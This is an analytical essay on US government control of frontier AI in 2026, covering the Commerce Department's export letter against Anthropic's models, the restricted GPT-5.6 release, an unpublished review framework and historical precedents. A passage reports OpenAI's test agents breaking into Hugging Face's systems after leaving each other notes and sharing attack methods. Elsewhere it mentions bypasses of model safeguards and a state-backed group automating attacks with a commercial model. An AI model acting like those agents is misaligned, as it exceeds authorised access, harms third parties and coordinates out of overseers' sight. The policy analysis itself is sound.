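Tillipman also explains how the review could become compulsory without a licensing law. All the main developers sell to the government or want to. If an agency choosing between two chatbots gave extra credit to the one whose developer took part in the review, the losing developer would probably take part next time. Once most bidders were taking part, the agency could require all of them to do so without excluding many. Contractors that build the models into their own products would then pass the requirement on to their suppliers, including developers with no government contract.

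FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud computing, followed a similar path. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and was later written into statute. Tillipman predicted in June that AI reviews would develop the same way. This was still only a prediction, but developers had just seen the Pentagon blacklist a contractor over a contract dispute.

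### The letter of 12 June

By June, Anthropic had released two new models. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards that made it refuse many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to a limited group of customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

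At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model or provide it to any foreign person anywhere. "Foreign person" includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the requirement applied to some of Anthropic's own staff.

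The department had used an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice telling one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how officials usually use these letters. They might, for example, tell an American chip manufacturer that it needs a licence to sell to a certain Chinese customer because the chips could end up in a weapons programme. Such a letter names a few risky buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

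Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. It told customers that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Many people used Fable through other companies' software, which made it harder to tell who was a foreigner. For example, if an Ohio firm had built Fable into a tool for its engineers, and one of them was a Canadian on a work visa, Anthropic would have received requests from the firm's account without knowing which engineer had typed them. Answering the Canadian would have broken the order.

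### Officials' reasons and Anthropic's reply

According to news reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. If the method gave ordinary users the full hacking abilities of Mythos, foreign intelligence services could use those abilities too. The law firm thought publicly known facts supported the government's concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person.

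The need for speed also counted in the government's favour. Officials who believed the report would have wanted to act before the method spread, and a letter takes effect much faster than a new regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

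Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and complained that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company said it had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order and found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It added that testers from the American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

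Anthropic acknowledged that no developer could yet build perfect safeguards, and that someone would probably find a general way to bypass them eventually. It relied on making bypasses narrow or difficult and on monitoring for people who used them. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new frontier model. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

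Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but officials could have tested its central claim by trying the same tasks on other companies' models. If those models did as well, closing Fable protected very little. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right about this bypass.

Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. It suggested that Commerce could settle the matter by explaining the threat publicly and telling other developers whether they faced similar restrictions. On 18 June Lutnick received a letter from Congress about what the order meant for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

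### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets them require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

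The second provision fits the worry about foreign spies but not the scope of the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order applied equally to people from other countries, such as Canada. The letter did not specify how the models would be used in military intelligence.

Both provisions also depend on an export taking place. The rule on deemed exports applies only when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had also treated remote use of software as not an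 export, and companies had relied on those opinions since.

Commerce could answer that access sometimes does reveal the technology. In *distillation*, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules on ordinary software weaken this argument. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, though slowly and with difficulty, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export.

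Under another theory, suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. That could apply to an answer explaining how to build part of a missile. But Lutnick's letter did not identify any such items and restricted the models as a whole.

The department therefore seems to have stretched its powers, at least over people who only used the models over the internet. Its case was stronger for employees who handled the weights directly. A bill already before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted the department already had it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute.

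### Eighteen days

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This made sense if officials worried mainly about who was using a model, because they could check a list of organisations but not the public. Fable's protection depended on the safeguards that someone had reportedly bypassed.

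According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, and that suitable safeguards were in place. He added that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models, but gave no details.

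On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | General public | Limited group of customers |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved organisations |
| 30 June | No export licence needed | No export licence needed |

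The reversal doesn't show whether the order was justified, since Anthropic may have fixed a real problem or officials may have found that the problem was small. Either way, the company had promised to cooperate on future releases. Withdrawing the order also left a judge with much less to decide in Legion's week-old lawsuit, as had happened in the case over Bernstein's encryption program. Companies and allied governments had learned that an American official could cut off, without warning, a tool they used for their own security.

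The order also reversed the administration's earlier position. In 2025 the administration had withdrawn Biden-era controls on model weights, which would not even have covered ordinary use of a model over the internet.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

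OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 and said it hoped to release the model broadly within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The release included three versions, among them Sol, the most powerful, and Luna, a cheaper version designed for speed.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had. Axios reported that they had approved the companies taking part. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It called the limit a short-term step toward wider availability while the administration worked out a repeatable process.

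A short delay helped security somewhat, because the first users could repair flaws in their own systems before attackers got the same tool. The trusted partners in the executive order had the same purpose. OpenAI also avoided a sudden shutdown, since it could plan a limited release and keep its customers on older models. It was legally free to refuse the request, but it had good reason to wonder what would happen if it did, because less than two weeks earlier Anthropic had to withdraw two products after receiving a letter.

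### The unpublished framework

Officials finished designing the voluntary review by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, they went over it at the White House with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The companies had sent in corrections to an earlier draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text.

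What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private. It has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk.
- Officials from several agencies conduct the review, which lasts up to 30 days.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
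- Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, one person told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one (*Scoop*, 2026). That is workable for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models plainly qualify, but a smaller company that has just caught up can only reliably find out whether its model qualifies by asking.

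Nolan thinks the limits on employees would restrict a developer's own staff. If so, the developer might have to stop using its best model internally while officials examined it, which could slow its research. Critics had complained that earlier proposals ignored what companies do with models before releasing them.

OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security testing that involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents began leaving one another notes and sharing partial methods of attack in an internal software store. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent that. The framework also lacked a process for companies to report such incidents publicly, though the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

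### Why officials kept it private

The benchmark and the threshold for covered models were classified, but the order did not require secrecy for the rest of the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may reasonably want to hide security arrangements from people trying to steal a model, but that doesn't explain why they would withhold the basic definition of a covered model or the names of the agencies that conduct reviews.

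In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a group of more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helped the largest companies because most small and open-source developers had not seen the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A White House official replied only that the administration was still working with industry on implementation.

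### Leaving out open models

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and makes clear that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) connects the exemption with the administration's competing aims of reducing security risks and avoiding rules heavy enough to lose the race with China. Open models were cheaper but less capable than the best closed ones.

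Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist who works on AI, said in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Officials had considered other measures, such as limits on American companies that host Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

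Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could help Chinese open models. American companies that publish their model weights were unsure whether they benefited. They avoided a delay of up to 30 days, but customers might prefer closed models that the government had already examined.

The exemption also covers open models, for which an early review could matter most. If officials find a problem in a closed model after its release, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This objection is weaker while open models remain well behind the frontier, because officials will usually have examined a closed model with similar abilities first. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in August officials told companies they were considering extending the framework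 to open models.

### Was it licensing?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, thought the public needed to see the rulebook to know whether it worked. Both groups objected to leaving the decision to private dealings between officials and companies.

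Supporters could point to the text of the order, which states that it does not create a mandatory licence and sets no penalty for not taking part. A developer can therefore skip the voluntary review without breaking the law, whereas releasing a product without a required licence would be illegal. Officials can also adjust a voluntary arrangement quickly as models change, and the companies helped shape the terms of this one.

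Critics can reply that the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models. It left the government's other powers intact, and ten days later Commerce used export law to take two models off the market. But Anthropic had already released those models, and officials were responding to a reported fault. Commerce's June order shows that the government can stop a release without a licensing law, but not that officials would do so merely because a developer had declined a review. No major developer is known to have declined one.

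The word "licensing" overstates the legal duty the framework places on developers, but a formal licensing law would protect many of them better. Applicants for a licence normally know which products need one, how long a decision should take and where to appeal. Under the framework, developers have a 30-day limit but no public threshold, and the executive order gives them no right they can enforce in court.

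### Bills in Congress and the position in December

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July, after news of the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte and the Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the sponsors. It would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, with lighter duties for smaller companies. It would also replace differing state rules, a change many companies wanted. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,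 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan wanted to put a civilian agency in charge, one whose decisions the public could see and question.

Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would directly authorize the kind of action Commerce took in June under export law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add containment rules to keep models from getting out of their test environments (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

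Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The voluntary review remains in the meantime. The White House had not published its framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed matters that were still unclear, including whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. The White House had apparently still not published the framework by early December.

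## What carries over to frontier AI and what does not

The results of earlier controls are a good guide to AI only if AI resembles the older technologies in the ways that shaped those results. Scholars had been comparing AI with those technologies for years before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic.

### Three studies of the precedents

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer asked whether each technology was dangerous, whether it had both civilian and military uses, whether newcomers found it hard to compete, and whether it depended on physical things that a government could control. Nuclear technology met all four criteria. Encryption was risky and had both kinds of use, but newcomers could compete easily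 and governments had nothing physical to control.

The right precedent for AI therefore depends on how AI develops. If dangerous models keep needing expensive equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer thinks something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might work. If AI poses little danger, private bodies could set the rules, as they do for the internet. The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to build. For that case, Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls or adopting any other policy that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights, and prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering.

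In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered microbes might cause cancer, and leading scientists stopped certain experiments until they understood the risk. Laboratories in universities and industry all observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume.

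The Asilomar biologists showed that scientists can restrain themselves in peacetime, which Szilard failed to arrange in 1939. But they were a small group with a narrow question about laboratory safety, and they expected their pause to end. Later calls for a halt to editing human embryos involved more people and deeper ethical disagreements, and a Chinese scientist announced the first edited babies in 2018 anyway. AI looks more like embryo editing. A 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, and Vermeer notes that many of its signatories ignored it.

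*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software, private companies lead it, it changes quickly, and nothing like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it offers ideas such as deterrence, as well as examples of what to avoid and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously.

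In 1946, the United States proposed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. One work that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and that rivals would reject a similar plan for AI. This warning applies even if AI is nothing like nuclear weapons, because it depends on how rival governments behave.

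*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, studies how the American government, companies and researchers struggled over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three fields, as the technology matured, the government funded a smaller share of the research and tried harder to stop companies from spreading the technology abroad. In biotechnology and cryptography, it also tried to stop researchers from spreading knowledge. This conflict hardly arose in aerospace, because most researchers already worked for the government or its suppliers.

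Leung predicted that the government would try to control AI more tightly, using tools such as export controls, and that companies would face more pressure to serve national defence. Both predictions seem consistent with the events of 2026. Leung also expected researchers to lose political influence, despite the employee protests at AI companies at the time, and the main disputes of 2026 were indeed between officials and companies. The model assumes that companies want profit and treat military demand as a chance to earn it, so it is less helpful for explaining Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes.

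### The cases side by side

None of these studies covers quite the same issues as the cases of the chain reaction, public-key cryptography, altered flu and satellite images. The table compares those four cases with AI.

| | Chain reaction, 1939–45 | Public-key ciphers, 1976–2000 | Altered flu, 2011–12 | Satellite images, 1999–2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | Two laboratories, then several governments | A few dozen researchers, then software companies worldwide | Two laboratories | A few companies and governments | A few companies, with others not far behind |
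| **Scarce physical inputs** | Uranium, pure graphite or heavy water | None | Virus samples, secure laboratories | Satellites and launches | Advanced chips |
| **Ease of copying** | Papers easy, bombs very hard | Easy | Paper easy, virus needs skill | Pictures easy, satellites hard | Easy for anyone who has the weights |
| **Available abroad** | Yes, the knowledge | Yes, over 800 products by 1999 | Yes, one laboratory was Dutch | A little in 2001, much more by 2026 | Yes, though the best open models are weaker |
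| **Who paid** | Private lenders, then governments | Government grants, then companies | Government grants | Investors, with government a major customer | Investors and customers |
| **Where the danger lay** | Papers, then an object | Papers and software | A paper and an object | A service | A service, or a file once the weights are out |

The last row matters most, because the same model can be offered as a service or released as a file. As long as a company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can refuse requests, keep records or cut off customers, much as a satellite company can decline to sell a picture. Once the weights are public, officials have the same problem they had with PGP. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

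Offering a model only as a service doesn't make it safe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes a case that Anthropic reported in late 2025. A group backed by the Chinese state built its own software around a commercially available model and used it to automate most of an attack on about 30 targets. An AI company may find it hard to tell an attacker's question from a defender's, whereas a satellite company knows which place a customer wants to see.

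Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht argues that encryption controls failed because ciphers were too elusive to control, whereas AI depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. Officials could use the most advanced models to monitor chips and watch for competitors. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

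Controlling chips is a much better option than any officials had against ciphers, but it has limits. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, inspectors would struggle to find hidden chips because they aren't radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model's weights. A model that takes thousands of chips to train can be run on far fewer. Vermeer adds that hardware controls would fail if people could eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers. American rules also can't control the chips already in Chinese data centres.

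Klyman and Piliero thought AI had already spread too widely for a nuclear approach, since companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. That count overstates the difficulty, because it includes many models well behind the frontier. How far those models lag matters more than how many there are. In June 2026 RUSI reported that some open models were closing in on the best closed ones in cybersecurity tests, though closed models still led at the hardest kinds of attack. Holding back a closed model therefore delays the spread of its capabilities, probably by months rather than years.

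How much a few extra months help depends on the danger. Companies can use the time to repair software flaws, but nobody can immunize a population against a new pathogen that quickly. The early access that officials arranged in 2026 would therefore do much less against a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

Restrictions also encourage foreign competitors, as they did when the German company Brokat won bank customers from American software makers. RUSI links the June cut-off to a growing push for home-grown AI in Europe, and notes that British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a national frontier model. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. A country can adopt an open model faster than it could launch a satellite, so foreign alternatives may matter sooner for AI than they did for satellite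 images.

The flu researchers depended on public grants, so officials could attach conditions to the money. This tool is almost no use with the leading AI companies, which don't depend on grants. They do want government contracts, so their position is closer to that of the aerospace companies in Leung's study, though those companies relied on the government for much more of their income.

### Free speech and model weights

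Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, asked how American courts might treat policies that require secrecy for AI research or a licence to release models. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that developers use to train and run models. People write these algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in universities, much as Bernstein did with his encryption program. Model weights probably lack this protection because they only instruct a machine.

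If that is right, the government could more easily stop a company from publishing a model than from publishing an account of how it made the model. A competitor with enough chips could use that account to make its own. Restricting weights would therefore work best against people who lack chips, such as criminals and small groups, and worst against rival governments.

Making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court required the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks would meet this standard, and their doubt is more credible because they want dangerous AI restricted. They wrote in September 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A court would now have better evidence that AI can cause damage, but the government would still have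 to connect that damage to a particular paper.

A licensing system would have a better chance. Mark and Scher say that if courts treat releasing a model as speech, the system would need clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The voluntary framework of 2026 would be vulnerable to much the same objections that Bernstein raised if officials made it compulsory without publishing its standard or adding an appeal.

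A court might also see some safety tests as restrictions on the content of speech. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, for example, concerns what the model writes. The government would then have to show a compelling reason for the test and keep it narrow. Mark and Scher are somewhat reassured by a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in conflict resolution for two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack.

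The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help given directly to named groups, whereas a developer who publishes a model doesn't know who will download it. Justice Department lawyers made a similar distinction in 1981 between a company advising a foreign customer and a lecturer addressing strangers.

Another question is whether a model's answers are speech. Mark and Scher think courts will protect text a person produces with a model, as an extension of that person's own speech, but won't give the model its own rights. They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection throughout, since the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

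### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

The law on "born secret" nuclear information might already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. The government made much the same argument about the magazine article in the *Progressive* case. If officials suspected a model of revealing such information, they could subpoena its developer to examine the model's outputs.

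A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers, so only an answer that gets past the filters might be secret. With an open model, users can remove the filters. Zhang and Henderson therefore suggest that the weights themselves could be secret as soon as training puts secret information into them. The developer might then commit a crime by publishing weights that nobody had recognised as secret.

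Zhang and Henderson note that prosecutors could prove a developer had reason to expect harm by pointing to its own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in 2024 that models were getting closer to posing nuclear and biological risks. This would create a bad incentive by penalising the companies that are most open about what their models might do.

Developers would also have the problem Hellman had with the NSA. Without a security clearance, they can't know which details are secret, so they can't reliably test for them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance on testing. They also wonder whether controlling information is the right approach if an ordinary person with a chatbot can reconstruct a secret. For nuclear weapons, controlling uranium and plutonium is a good alternative, because a builder still needs one of them. The Atomic Energy Act offers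 nothing comparable against a model that writes software for attacking computers, the danger officials worried about most in 2026.

### Taking over the companies

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places nationalisation at the far end of a range of government controls. A government can start by requiring reports and tests, then approve particular releases, and then bring companies into secret military work, all without owning them. According to the essay, the United States will probably stop short of ownership unless there is a crisis, but it mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI.

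One argument for a takeover is that if the armed forces come to depend on a model, officials may not accept that a private company can forbid lawful uses of it. The Cairo Review lists other events that could push Washington towards a takeover, including a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, and a Chinese breakthrough. Ownership would also give the government control over what happens inside a company before a model is released, which rules about customers can't provide. Harm can occur at that stage, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

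The government can inspect a company without owning it. Satellite companies stayed private under licences that let officials check their records and restrict their pictures. Similar rules for AI companies could cover internal testing and the security of model weights. A takeover would also raise disputes over compensation, patents and the Constitution that courts could take years to settle.

The Manhattan Project is a poor model for another reason. Its physicists needed the government's help to build anything, while AI companies already have equipment and customers. The companies' researchers could also leave. According to the Cairo Review, fear of losing talent is one reason that China, which has much more power over its companies, prefers to steer them through purchasing, standards and access to computing power.

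A government takeover would not guarantee secrecy either. The Soviets spied on Los Alamos despite its tight security. A study by Ord, which Hatz discusses, concludes from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind even under equally tight security.

Rules on access also have faults. RUSI accepts that developers may give vetted experts more powerful versions of a model than the public gets, but objects to a secret threshold that outsiders can't challenge. Without a common standard, each company bargains with the government alone, and a company that officials have just blacklisted can hardly refuse them. European Union law instead gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. But RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

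Leicht fears that access rules will lead to tight state control anyway, as officials respond to each new scare with a restriction and later withdraw only part of it. Leicht proposes spreading power among Congress, civilian agencies and independent evaluators, who could build up more expertise than the intelligence agencies have. This would not stop a determined government, Leicht admits, but it would help in the more likely case that officials are worried and in a hurry, because they could turn to someone other than an intelligence agency.

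On the present evidence, access rules backed by inspection are a better choice than nationalisation. They can deal with most of the same dangers, and officials can tighten them later. Nationalisation would be much harder to reverse once the company's staff and customers had left. That judgement could change if a company hid a dangerous model or refused inspection.

### Whether famous cases mislead

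All of this reasoning relies on a few famous cases that may not be typical. People remember the chain reaction because it led to a bomb, and the encryption dispute because the researchers fought back in public. A discovery that alarmed officials and then came to nothing leaves few records, and a control that worked without publicity may still be classified. Hatz cites related warnings from other scholars that history can't be rerun without a particular decision, that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased.

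The bias could make discoveries by outsiders look more dangerous than they usually are, by leaving out false alarms, or make controls look less effective, by leaving out successes that drew little attention. Thousands of secrecy orders are in force in the United States, and hardly anyone has heard of the inventions they cover.

One remedy is to choose cases by rule. Leung scored seven technologies on economic value, importance to security and range of uses, then chose three. Leung excluded nuclear technology, the most popular comparison for AI, because its uses were too narrow. This method avoids picking cases for their outcomes, but all three technologies were successful, and the thesis covered them only in the United States.

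A few cases can also show how a control fails, even if they can't show how often. Flerov's letter to Stalin shows that a rival can notice when scientists stop publishing, but not how many other such silences went unnoticed. Estimating that requires large samples with a comparison group, as in Gross's study of wartime patents. But those patents covered inventions that could be described on paper in the 1940s, and their secrecy had a definite end. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI models.
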